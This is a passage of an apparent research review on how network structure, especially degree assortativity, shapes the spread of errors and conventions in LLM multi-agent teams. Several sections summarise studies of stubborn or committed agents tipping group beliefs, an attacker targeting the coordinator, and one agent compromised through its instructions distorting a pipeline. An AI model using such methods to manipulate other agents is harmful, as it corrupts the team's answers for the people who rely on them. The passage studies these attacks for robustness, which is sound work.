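*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers a longer period on Chirper.ai, another platform for AI agents. It analyzes a year of posts by 32,000 agents, which choose whom to follow. Following an agent is probably a better proxy for reading its posts than replying to it once. The study found assortativity coefficients of 0.13 for political leaning and 0.064 for toxic posting, both lower than in comparable human networks. These coefficients measure homophily, so they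 don't show whether Chirper's hubs follow each other.

### Networks that language models grow themselves

An experiment can remove the feed, the spam and the human operators. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had four language models from 2024 and 2025 grow networks one member at a time:

1. Start with four members, all linked to each other.
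2. Tell the model that it is a new member joining a social network. In most versions, also give it an attribute such as "liberal" or "conservative".
3. Show it 50 existing members chosen at random, with each one's number of connections and, where used, the same attribute.
4. Ask it to pick exactly three of them, and add those links.
5. Repeat until the network has 350 members.

The average $r$ was negative for every model and every attribute:

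| Model | Only connections shown | Weakest with an attribute | Strongest with an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.516 | −0.422 (politics) | −0.531 (ethnicity) |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.499 | −0.178 (religious practice) | −0.396 (gender) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.504 | −0.211 (politics) | −0.398 (gender) |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.465 | −0.326 (education) | −0.389 (gender) |

When the models saw only how many connections each member had, they mostly chose the best-connected members on the list. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that this may simply reflect the lack of any other information. A newcomer always starts with three links, so choosing popular members produces links between low and high degrees, even without a preference for contacts with a different degree.

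A rough calculation shows that a fixed rule could produce nearly the same $r$ as the language models. Suppose every newcomer links to the three best-connected members it sees. While the network has 50 members or fewer, newcomers see everyone and keep choosing the same three, who reach about 49 links each. After that, each of the three appears on a newcomer's list with probability $50/n$, where $n$ is the current number of members. By 350 members, each has gained about $50 \ln 7 \approx 97$ more links, for a total of about 146. The fourth best-connected member ends with about 84 links, the tenth with about 36, and most members with only three. These degrees and links give an $r$ of about −0.5, as the language models did.

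Random networks with the same degrees would have an $r$ of roughly −0.45 by a similar estimate, so nearly all the disassortativity in this example comes from the size of the hubs rather than from who links to whom. A milder preference for popular members has a much weaker effect. Baumann and Starnini's networks with hubs grew under such a preference and had an average $r$ of only −0.08.

Adding an attribute usually made $r$ less negative, because the models then chose partly by similarity. For politics, the attribute coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.98 for all four models, so liberals and conservatives hardly linked to each other. Despite this almost complete homophily, the networks stayed disassortative by degree, with $r$ between −0.21 and −0.42, because each political camp could still have its own hubs.

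The experiment shows how these models choose from a list of strangers when they join a network. After joining, members never drop a link and gain one only when a newcomer chooses them, so the experiment doesn't show whom they would keep talking to.

### Teams with a coordinator

Agents that work on a task often have even more unequal roles, as in Han and colleagues' design with a central agent. Anthropic's Research feature has a lead agent that gives subtasks to other agents and collects their findings. If those agents communicate only with the lead agent, the network is a two-way star with an $r$ of −1.

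An extra layer of management changes $r$ only a little. If a coordinator directs three team leaders, and each leader directs three workers, $r$ is about −0.81. Links between workers have a larger effect. If six workers under one coordinator also check each other's work in pairs, $r$ rises from −1 to −0.5. If all six read each other's work, every agent has the same degree and $r$ is undefined.

Some frameworks have no coordinator. Li and colleagues describe MetaGPT, which imitates a software company's workflow, and MacNet, which arranges agents in a network where messages never loop back. A framework's name therefore isn't enough to work out $r$.

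The values for coordinator teams describe declared designs rather than actual use. A researcher would have to calculate the $r$ of a deployed system from its message logs, ideally counting only messages that the recipient used.

### Does a negative $r$ make agreement easier?

If Mutlu and Garibay's result carries over, these networks should reach consensus more easily than assortative ones, whether the shared conclusion is right or wrong. However, most of their values of $r$ lie outside the simulated range. Neutral networks also reached consensus more easily than assortative ones, so there is little reason to expect that raising $r$ from −0.2 to zero would prevent agreement. Any benefit would come from making the network assortative, which may be impossible without making the agents' degrees more equal.

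The theory applies more naturally to coordinator teams than to Moltbook, because team members work towards a joint answer and the coordinator has to read what the workers send. Threshold models assume that agents keep checking what their contacts think. There is little sign of this in the Moltbook discussions studied by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts and that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of the discussions.

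In the threshold theory of very large networks, a negative $r$ generally makes a single error less likely to spread. But coordinator teams are so small that whether an error spreads depends mostly on which agent makes it.

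## What if the best-connected agents hold the wrong belief?

Under a threshold rule, a hub linked to many agents with few contacts usually blocks a single error. If the hub is wrong, those links spread the error instead. An agent whose only two contacts are mistaken hubs receives only the error, even if nearly all the other agents are right.

### A minority that looks like a majority

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, studied the majority illusion, in which a belief that few agents hold is the majority view among the contacts of many. In their smallest example, three of 14 agents hold a belief. If these are the well-connected ones, each of the other 11 agents sees the belief in at least half of its contacts. If three other agents in the same network hold it instead, no agent sees it in that many of its contacts. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social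 Networks* (2024) gives an example from a real karate club with 34 members, where 24 members see a belief in at least half of their friends when a particular eight of the others hold it.

The illusion arises because a hub is a contact of many agents, so its belief counts many times. It counts most with agents that have few other contacts, since each contact of an agent with $k$ contacts makes up $1/k$ of what that agent sees. Averaged over all $N$ agents, the share of contacts that appear to hold the belief is

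$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in W}\;\sum_{j \sim i}\frac{1}{k_j},$$

where $W$ is the set of agents that hold the belief and the inner sum runs over the contacts of agent $i$. A hub with ten contacts adds 10 to the sum if those contacts have no one else to listen to, but only 1 if they have ten contacts each. Disassortative wiring puts hubs next to agents with few contacts, so it makes the sum larger when hubs hold the belief. Lerman and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a formula for how degrees mix.

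They tested it on networks of 10,000 agents with very unequal degrees. They rewired each network to change $r$ while keeping every degree fixed, then gave the belief to 5% of the agents and moved it step by step towards the hubs. In the networks with the largest hubs, 60% to 80% of agents could see the belief in more than half of their contacts. The illusion grew stronger as $r$ fell, the hubs became larger and the belief became more concentrated among them. It was much weaker in networks where agents had similar degrees.

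Lerman and colleagues also used six real networks, with $r$ from −0.22 to 0.27. In the three disassortative ones (political blogs, Twitter users and Enron emails), as many as 60% to 70% of agents saw most of their neighbors holding a belief that only 20% of all agents held. The effect was weaker in the assortative networks, though these also differed from the others in ways besides $r$. The researchers chose who held the belief, so the experiment doesn't show that hubs hold minority views in practice. *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports that networks with the same degrees and the same $r$ can still differ somewhat in how strong the illusion is.

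Reply networks on Moltbook have similarly negative values of $r$. The illusion could therefore be strong there, but only if the hubs are more likely than other agents to be wrong.

### Beliefs unrelated to degree

In *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi (2025) simulated groups in which degree had no effect on belief. They generated about 1.9 million random networks of 20 to 101 agents and gave each agent one of two opinions at random. Some networks linked agents purely at random, and others had hubs and many triangles. An agent was under a majority illusion if most of its contacts held the group's minority opinion.

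Assortativity ($r$) was only weakly correlated with the share of agents under the illusion, at −0.12 in the purely random networks and −0.08 in those with hubs. How evenly the group was split had much stronger correlations, 0.63 and 0.57, because a nearly even split is easy to misjudge from a few contacts. In the purely random networks, illusions were rarest when $r$ was near zero and more common on either side, so the small negative correlation is misleading. The networks with hubs almost never had a positive $r$, so they provide little evidence about assortative mixing.

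Venema-Los and colleagues also proved that in a ring or a complete graph, it is impossible for most agents to be under the illusion. If ties also count as illusions, no network structure rules out the illusion.

*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, July 2026) proves that if each agent's opinion is random and one opinion is more likely than the other, the probability that most agents are under a majority illusion falls to zero as the network grows. The proof requires most pairs of agents to be more than two links apart, which excludes the star. In a star, the outer agents hear only the hub, so a mistaken hub misleads all of them. If each agent independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the hub misleads the others 20% of the time, however many agents the team has.

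The result can change when belief depends on degree. Venema-Los and colleagues analyzed a model in which a few agents have very large numbers of contacts, and gave the belief to every agent with more than ten contacts. For suitable parameters, at most about 21% of agents hold the belief, but it is the majority view among the contacts of at least 55%. The probability that most agents are under the illusion then approaches 1 as the network grows. The researchers chose the parameters to make the proof work, so the proof shows that such networks exist but not that they are common. In purely random networks, which lack very large hubs, the probability still fell to zero even though agents with more contacts were more likely to hold the minority belief.

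So the important question for AI agents is whether errors tend to occur at hubs. Baumann and Starnini's measurements suggest that a lone error tends to spread first to agents with few contacts, while an error that is already common may reach hubs early, and the hubs can then make it look even more common. In a designed team, the coordinator's errors also depend on its model and instructions, and an attacker may target the coordinator.

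### Two mistaken agents in a team of five

A team small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on who is wrong. Agents A and B have three contacts each, while c, d and e have two each. A and B start with a wrong belief, and any other agent adopts it permanently once more than half of its contacts hold it. These degrees allow only two designs, apart from swapping which agent sits where:

- **$r$ = −1.** A and B each link to c, d and e. All three hear the error from both of their contacts and adopt it, so all five agents end up wrong.
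- **$r$ = −1/3.** The links are A–B, A–c, A–d, B–c, B–e and d–e. Agent c hears only A and B, so it adopts the error. Agents d and e each have one wrong contact and one right one, which is exactly half, so they don't. The error stops at three agents.

In both designs, 40% of the agents start out wrong. By the formula above, the average agent sees the error in 60% of its contacts in the first design and 53% in the second. The second figure is lower because A and B are linked to each other, which leaves each with one fewer link to the other agents.

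The second design avoids a wrong consensus, but three of its five agents are still wrong. If the team decides by majority vote, both designs give the wrong answer. The result also depends on how agents treat ties. If half of an agent's contacts were enough to persuade it, all five would end up wrong in either design.

The advantage of the second design disappears if any two agents may be the mistaken ones. There are ten possible pairs:

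| Agents wrong at the end | Pairs with this result at $r$ = −1 | Pairs with this result at $r$ = −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 | 4 |
| Three | 0 | 3 |
| Only the original two | 6 | 3 |

If each of the ten pairs is equally likely to be the mistaken one, the chance of a wrong consensus is 40% in both designs, but the chance of a wrong majority is 40% at $r$ = −1 and 70% at $r$ = −1/3. The less disassortative design ($r$ = −1/3) does better for only two pairs and worse for four. If A and B are mistaken, it prevents a wrong consensus but not a wrong majority. If d and e are mistaken, the error stays with those two, whereas at $r$ = −1 it reaches everyone.

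A and B can recover if agents are allowed to change their minds. Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen agent adopts the majority belief among its contacts, or keeps its own if they are tied. If A and B start out wrong, the first design ends with everyone wrong 30% of the time and everyone right otherwise. The second never ends with everyone wrong, but 33% of the time it gets stuck with A, B and c wrong, so a wrong majority is slightly more likely than in the first design.

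### Overturning a convention from the hubs

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested hub placement with actual language models. Their agents play a naming game with two possible words, such as "tall" and "short". Two linked agents each say a word and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nobody tells it to seek agreement across the whole group.

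Querying a model for every move would be too expensive in groups of up to 100,000 agents, so Passaro and colleagues reused tables from earlier work. To make the tables, researchers had described every possible memory to a model and recorded how likely it was to output each word. The tables cover 11 pairs of words and four models from 2024 or 2025 (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). Simulations with such tables closely match those that query the models directly.

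Each agent could talk to everyone or was part of one of three sparser networks:

- a regular network in which everyone has four contacts;
- a network with nearly equal degrees and 4.8 contacts on average;
- a network with very unequal degrees and 8.6 contacts on average, where the largest hubs have up to 100.

To test how secure a convention is, Passaro and colleagues started groups of 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, except for some committed agents that always said the other word. They then looked for the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The medians over all models and word pairs depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

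| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal degrees | Nearly equal degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In every case tested, the share of the population that had to be committed was smallest, or tied for smallest, when the committed agents were hubs, and largest, or tied for largest, when they had few contacts. In seven of the cases where they had few contacts, the entire population had to be committed.

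Most of the hubs' advantage seems to come from interacting more often. The simulation picks a random link for each interaction, so an agent with ten times as many contacts takes part ten times as often. In the network with very unequal degrees, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 contacts each, which gives them about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents and the least-connected 35% each have the same share, to within a percentage point. In the network with nearly equal degrees, the same estimate gives about 13% for all three positions. This calculation, which Passaro and colleagues don't make, suggests that a convention falls when committed agents account for a certain share of participation in interactions, wherever they are in the network.

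If every agent in an AI team spoke once per round, a hub would lose part of this advantage. It would still reach more agents than others do, but it wouldn't speak to each of them more often.

### What degree correlation might change

Passaro and colleagues generated networks with uncorrelated degrees, so their results do not test assortativity. The calculation with link ends still suggests how assortativity might affect the hubs' influence. With neutral mixing, committed hubs that have 16% of the link ends take part in 16% of the other agents' interactions. This share would rise to about 19% if the hubs had no links to each other. It would fall to 9.5% if half of their links ran to each other, because those links would not reach the other agents.

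Overturning a convention should take fewer committed hubs when mixing is disassortative and more when it is assortative. This prediction is consistent with the majority illusion, but nobody has tested it with these models. An average could also hide clusters of agents that hear from committed hubs much more often than the rest and switch first.

The words in the naming game are neither true nor false, and agents discussing facts can check evidence or give reasons, so the results on position probably carry over to factual errors better than the exact percentages do. The closest equivalent to a right answer is the word a population prefers when it starts without a convention. In fully connected groups, it took more committed agents to overturn the preferred word than the other word in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. The same effect would protect a correct consensus if the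 models lean towards the truth, but a wrong one if they share a misconception.

### Results that depend on the model

When the committed agents were in random positions, sparse networks were usually easier to tip than fully connected ones, but not for every model. These are the median shares needed:

| Model | Word being overturned | Four contacts each | Very unequal degrees | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
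| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Llama reversed the order when the committed agents opposed its preferred word, and QwQ showed no clear trend. Llama's other conventions were fragile. For six word pairs on the network with very unequal degrees, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention. The table leaves out cases in which the convention collapsed without any committed agents, which happened only with Llama. A test on one model could therefore make a team running on another seem safer than it is.

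Topology also affected how quickly groups without committed agents reached agreement. GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4 settled fastest when fully connected and slowest with four contacts each. QwQ took up to 12.2 times as long with four contacts as when fully connected, but at most 1.8 times as long with 16. Most Llama word pairs didn't follow this order, and three reversed it. On the network with very unequal degrees, hubs usually reached a given rate of successful coordination slightly before other agents. Passaro and colleagues attribute this mainly to hubs having more interactions.

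The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its fully connected groups of 100,000 agents always settled on "she" rather than "he", while groups of the same size with four contacts per agent always settled on "he". Assortativity cannot be the cause of this difference, because $r$ is undefined in both networks.

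In one case, whether the group agreed at all depended on the network. Llama groups of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when they were fully connected. They always agreed when connected by the regular network or the one with nearly equal degrees. When degrees were very unequal, they agreed in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and never in larger groups. These results are further evidence that making a network sparser doesn't always make consensus less likely. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's contacts before each interaction, groups on the regular and nearly equal networks stopped agreeing, so agreement required lasting contacts and not just a small number of them.

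### One stubborn agent in a small team

Passaro and colleagues studied large populations, whereas most agent teams are small. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyzed how much a single stubborn agent can sway a star or a fully connected group. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for discussions among people. In each round, an agent mixes its original belief $s_i$, its current belief $b_i$ and the weighted average of its contacts' beliefs:

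$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\Bigl[\alpha b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

Here $\gamma$ measures an agent's attachment to its original belief, $\alpha$ measures its reluctance to move from its current one, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to contact $j$. Yazici and colleagues had found that the DeGroot model, which omits attachment to original beliefs, predicted language models' conclusions no better than guessing. Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matched discussions among agents from several model families.

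If $\gamma$ is zero for everyone except one agent that never changes its mind, that agent eventually persuades the whole group from any position. Its position affects only how long this takes. If the others keep some attachment to their original beliefs, each settles on a mixture in which its contacts' average has weight

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\gamma\alpha}$$

and its original belief has the rest. The stubborn agent's influence can then be expressed as its share of the group's average final belief. With $\psi$ = 0.5 and equal weight on every contact, the formulas give these shares:

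| Position of the stubborn agent | Team of 6 | Team of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 50% |
| Member of a fully connected group | 31% | 2.0% |
| Outer agent of a star | 23% | 1.3% |

Abedini and colleagues proved that this order holds for every team of three or more, provided the other agents are equally open to influence and give the stubborn agent the same weight in each design. A star can therefore be safer than a fully connected group if the stubborn agent is a worker, or more dangerous if it is the coordinator. $r$ cannot explain this difference, because the network is the same and $r$ is −1 in both cases.

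A lone committed agent has much less power in most of Passaro and colleagues' simulations, where a convention usually survives until the committed share passes a tipping point. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, every message moves beliefs a little, so there is no tipping point and even a small minority has some effect. Which description fits better may depend on whether the task lets agents move gradually, as when they estimate a probability, or makes them choose between two words.

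Abedini and colleagues identify three protections: more agents, stronger attachment to original beliefs, and less trust in suspect contacts. Stronger attachment makes it harder for the group to agree on anything, including the right answer, so they propose lowering trust in suspicious agents during the discussion. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the influence of hostile agents while preserving cooperation. Adding agents requires more computing and does little against a mistaken coordinator. The coordinator's share in a team of $N$ is $\psi + (1-\psi)/N$, which never falls below $\psi$ no matter how many workers join.

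## What have experiments on communication topology shown about errors?

A mistaken coordinator can mislead a team that would otherwise be right, so it matters where in a network an error starts. Most experiments on topology measure more broadly how far an error spreads in a ring, a star or a complete graph. An error usually reaches more agents when there are more links, and a hub's error spreads further than a worker's. But changing the topology also changes the number of links or how many contacts each agent has, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of assortativity.

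### Six agents that followed a rule exactly

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted one false answer among six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and counted how many of the others accepted it. The agents worked on 36 fictional questions, each with two possible answers, in each of three networks. Every agent had two contacts in one network, four in another and five in the third. Because all agents within a network had the same number of contacts, $r$ is undefined for all three.

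Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. False reports from colleagues had a stated reliability of 0.80. Agents answered once, when the error first reached them, and passed it on only if they accepted it. For 12 of the questions, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. For the other 24, they ended the run after the first step.

| Contacts per agent | Average adoptions in the first step | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted (12 questions) |
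|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | 1/3 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The one third comes from the set-up. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Two of the six private sources, at 0.74 and 0.78, had lower stated reliability than the false report, so the agents holding them accepted it. The agent at 0.80 answered that it was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer. An agent with more contacts had more chances to reach one of the two persuadable agents. The experiment confirms how extra links spread an error under a known rule, but it doesn't measure how often a model accepts another agent's false claim when no reliability is stated.

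In the ring, the spread of an error also depends on which agents are neighbours. Niu and colleagues rotated the reliabilities around the network in a fixed order, which would keep the two persuadable agents side by side, and the averages in the table match that arrangement exactly. An error that starts next to the pair converts both of them, one after the other. If the two were on opposite sides of the ring, the first-step average would stay at 0.667, but the share that ever adopted would fall from 0.200 to 0.133, because neither could pass the error to the other. No agent's degree differs between the two arrangements. Wu and colleagues' measure captures whether persuadable agents are neighbours, but $r$ does not.

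### How fast does an error multiply?

To predict spreading in larger networks, Niu and colleagues track a single false claim and put each agent in one of four states:

- **Susceptible:** the claim is absent from the agent's active messages.
- **Exposed:** the agent has received the claim but has not repeated it.
- **Infectious:** the agent asserts, uses or passes on the claim as true.
- **Corrected:** the agent has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it.

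An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it. An infectious agent may later correct itself, and a corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the evidence, for example when the evidence drops out of its context. An agent can also check the claim before anyone mentions it. Researchers can assign every state from the messages alone.

The invasion factor $R_{\text{err}}$ is the rate at which the number of adopters grows from one generation to the next while the error is still rare. In general it is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines each link's exposure rate with each agent's chances of adopting and correcting. If all agents and links are alike, it simplifies to

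$$R_{\text{err}} = q\,\tau\,\lambda_1.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an exposure leads to adoption, $\tau$ is the number of exposures an adopter causes along each link before it corrects itself, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links between agents. The error tends to multiply if $R_{\text{err}}$ is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. $\lambda_1$ equals the number of contacts per agent in a regular network and $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a two-way star of $n$ agents.

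Xie and colleagues derived almost the same condition in *From Spark to Fire*. The error grows at first when $\beta\lambda_1 > \delta$, where $\beta$ is the probability per round that an adopter converts each contact and $\delta$ is the probability that the adopter drops the error.

In both models, as in simple disease models, each exposure to an error is a separate chance of adopting it, so hubs spread errors that they would often block under a threshold rule. The formula therefore suits errors that a single agent can pass to another, such as a plausible but outdated fact.

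Under this condition, growth also requires loops. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent and $\lambda_1$ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, an average of 92% of the agents included it in their output. An error can reach everyone in a short chain without multiplying, since each agent only has to pass it to the next.

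### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain a mistake

Removing links between agents can slow the spread of errors, but it also gives agents fewer chances to correct each other, so a team that doesn't communicate isn't necessarily the safest. Niu and colleagues proved a theorem about this trade-off.

Suppose each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its $k$ contacts. All $k+1$ answers are independent and right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. More contacts then make the agent more reliable, so a target reliability sets a minimum number of contacts, $k_*$. In any undirected network, $\lambda_1$ is at least the average degree, which is at least the minimum degree. If every agent is to meet the target,

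$$R_{\text{err}} \ge q\,\tau\,k_*.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, no reliable network can keep errors from multiplying. If it is below 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly $k_*$ contacts is reliable and keeps errors from multiplying, provided such a network exists. No other reliable network has a lower invasion factor.

Their example has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time alone, and a target of 90%. Every agent then needs at least 16 contacts. With $\tau$ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt the error:

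- At $q$ = 1/6, errors die out even in the complete graph, so only reliability limits the choice of network.
- At $q$ = 1/3, $\lambda_1$ must be below 25, so a regular network can have between 16 and 24 contacts per agent.
- At $q$ = 2/3, $\lambda_1$ must be below 12.5, which is impossible if everyone has at least 16 contacts.

The boundary at 1 is less sharp in simulations. The researchers counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the error. At $q$ = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 contacts (a factor of 0.64) and 19.6% of runs with 30 contacts (a factor of 1.20).

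The theorem depends heavily on the answers being independent, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. It also requires every agent to be reliable, whereas many teams need only one good final answer. For example, when $q$ = 2/3, a case the theorem rules out, the 32 agents can be connected as a star whose coordinator decides for the group. The coordinator votes over all 32 answers and is right about 96% of the time, while the invasion factor is only about 0.45. The workers are much less reliable, but nobody uses their answers directly. However, a mistaken coordinator gives a wrong final answer and also misleads two or three workers on average.

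### Where could assortativity enter?

With fixed exposure per link, assortativity can affect the invasion factor only through $\lambda_1$. Van Mieghem, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of assortativity and degree-preserving rewiring on the spectra of networks*, showed how the two are related by counting walks. A walk of $h$ hops is any route along $h$ links, and it may use the same link twice. If $N_h$ is the total number of such walks and $k_i$ is the degree of agent $i$, Newman's coefficient for two-way links becomes

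$$r = \frac{N_1N_3 - N_2^2}{N_1\sum_i k_i^3 - N_2^2}.$$

Swapping links without changing degrees leaves every term in the formula for $r$ fixed except $N_3$, the number of three-hop walks, so $r$ rises exactly when $N_3$ does. Because the largest eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda_1 \ge N_3/N_2$, raising $r$ this way also raises the lower bound on $\lambda_1$.

Comparing the three kinds of network with the same degrees as Han and colleagues' seven-agent tree shows the size of the effect. The last column gives the invasion factor for each kind if $q\tau$ = 0.45.

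| Links among the root and the two middle agents | $r$ | $N_3/N_2$ | $\lambda_1$ | $R_{\text{err}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root to both middle agents (the original tree) | −0.86 | 1.85 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| Middle agents to each other, and one to the root | −0.45 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| All three to each other | −0.03 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 1.04 |

The error tends to multiply only in the third network. But this network is also disconnected. Its two remaining agents link only to each other, so an error that starts among the other five can never reach them. Van Mieghem and colleagues saw the same pattern when they rewired real networks, including US air routes. Assortative rewiring raised $\lambda_1$ but fairly quickly split the networks into disconnected clusters, while disassortative rewiring lowered $\lambda_1$. An assortative network may thus let an error grow faster at first but still stop it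 from reaching everyone, much as in Dodds and Payne's threshold model.

A rising lower bound doesn't guarantee that $\lambda_1$ rises with every swap. In *Improving Network Degree Correlation by Degree-preserving Rewiring* (2024), the methods that raised $r$ most also tended to raise $\lambda_1$ most in router and flight networks. In power networks, the method that raised $r$ most was not the one that raised $\lambda_1$ most.

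For directed networks, Puravankara and Veetil proved that a disassortative swap lowers $\lambda_1$ if the network's leading eigenvectors rank the two senders in the swap by in-degree and the two readers by out-degree. They measure assortativity as the correlation between the sender's in-degree and the reader's out-degree, whereas Newman's directed version pairs the sender's out-degree with the reader's in-degree. Their pairing suits errors better, because an error multiplies fastest when agents with many sources write to agents with many readers.

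The direction of links matters even when degrees and assortativity stay the same. *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* (2013) found that networks with a larger share of one-way links always had a smaller $\lambda_1$. Errors could therefore grow at different rates in two agent teams with the same $r$ if only one team allows replies.

### When a fixed budget removes the effect

The formula $q\tau\lambda_1$ assumes that an agent with twice as many contacts causes twice as many exposures. That fits an agent whose message goes to every contact, all of whom read it in full. Suppose instead that each sender has a total of $b$ exposures to divide equally among its contacts, perhaps because it has a limited number of messages to send. Each adopter then produces $b$ exposures wherever it sits, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability $q$, so

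$$R_{\text{err}} = q\,b.$$

Niu and colleagues proved that this holds for every network in which each agent has at least one recipient, no matter how unequal the degrees are. Neither density nor $r$ appears in the formula. The same cancellation occurs if each reader divides a fixed amount of attention equally among the agents it reads.

The result holds only if all agents are equally susceptible. In Dodds and Payne's network of three- and four-contact agents, half of all link ends belong to each type. Suppose three-contact agents adopt with probability $q$ and four-contact agents never do. Only a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of an adopter's budget then goes to agents it could persuade, so the factor becomes $qb(1+r)/2$. If $qb$ = 1.5, the error multiplies only when $r$ is above 1/3. Assortativity thus matters again if susceptibility depends on degree, as Baumann and Starnini found for Mistral 7B.

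Even with equal susceptibility, the wiring of a finite network can affect how far an error spreads. In the simulations with 32 agents and $q$ = 2/3, a fixed budget gave a factor of 1.2 at every degree, but outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of contacts.

### What happens as links disappear?

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of the trade-off with actual models. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles spoke in a fixed order to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. In the densest design, each agent read the messages of every agent before it. The researchers then removed links at random until only a chain remained.

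The researchers ran two tests at each density. In the first, they made one agent give a wrong answer to each of 500 questions that the team of agents had answered correctly, then checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. In the second, they gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the team had got wrong. The score for the wrong answer's effect was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the densest design. The score for the right answer's effect was 10.5% higher in the densest design than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at moderate density.

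The raw differences were probably larger, because the score divides each agent's effect by the square root of its degree, which makes influence in dense networks look smaller. If the 19% is a relative reduction and degree counts links in both directions, a planted error changed the final answer at most about half as often in the chain as in the densest design. By the same reasoning, a planted right answer helped at least 1.7 times as often in the densest design as in the chain.

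The effect on ordinary accuracy was smaller. In later tests with GPT-4o on six benchmarks, teams averaged 85.3% with random networks, 84.5% with chains, 83.4% with trees and 82.2% with complete graphs, compared with 80.8% for a single agent. A method that designed a network for each question reached 91.4%. It was meant to give accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few, which affects which agents are hubs rather than whether hubs link to each other.

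Sparse networks limit how many agents receive an error, but they also leave fewer routes around the agent that made it. When Shen and colleagues attacked one agent through its instructions, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance, while the designed networks lost as little as 1.24%. They attribute the difference to bottlenecks: in a chain, every message passes through each agent, so one compromised agent can distort or withhold everything the earlier agents sent.

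These networks have no loops, so $\lambda_1$ is zero for all of them and the eigenvalue argument cannot explain the results. Assortativity is hardly more useful. If links are treated as two-way, $r$ is undefined for the densest design and −0.25 for the chain. If they are treated as one-way, $r$ is −0.5 for the densest design and undefined for the chain. Shen and colleagues don't report $r$ for the designs between these two. Removing a link also changes the degrees and often lengthens the paths between agents.

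### Chains, stars and complete graphs

Xie and colleagues tested six existing frameworks, each with three or four agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about where the team's data was stored, then tracked which agents relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent eventually did. In the sixth, a LangChain pipeline, an average of 89.2% did. The error spread one agent at a time in pipelines, reached all the workers at once in stars, and reached everyone within three steps in group chats. Some of these teams included a reviewer meant to catch mistakes.

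Because every outcome was so close to 100%, this test can compare how fast errors spread but can barely compare how far they finally reach. Where the error started made a much larger difference. In the two star frameworks, an error in the coordinator spread to the whole team, while an error in a worker reached an average of only 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This gap cannot come from $r$, which is the same in both cases.

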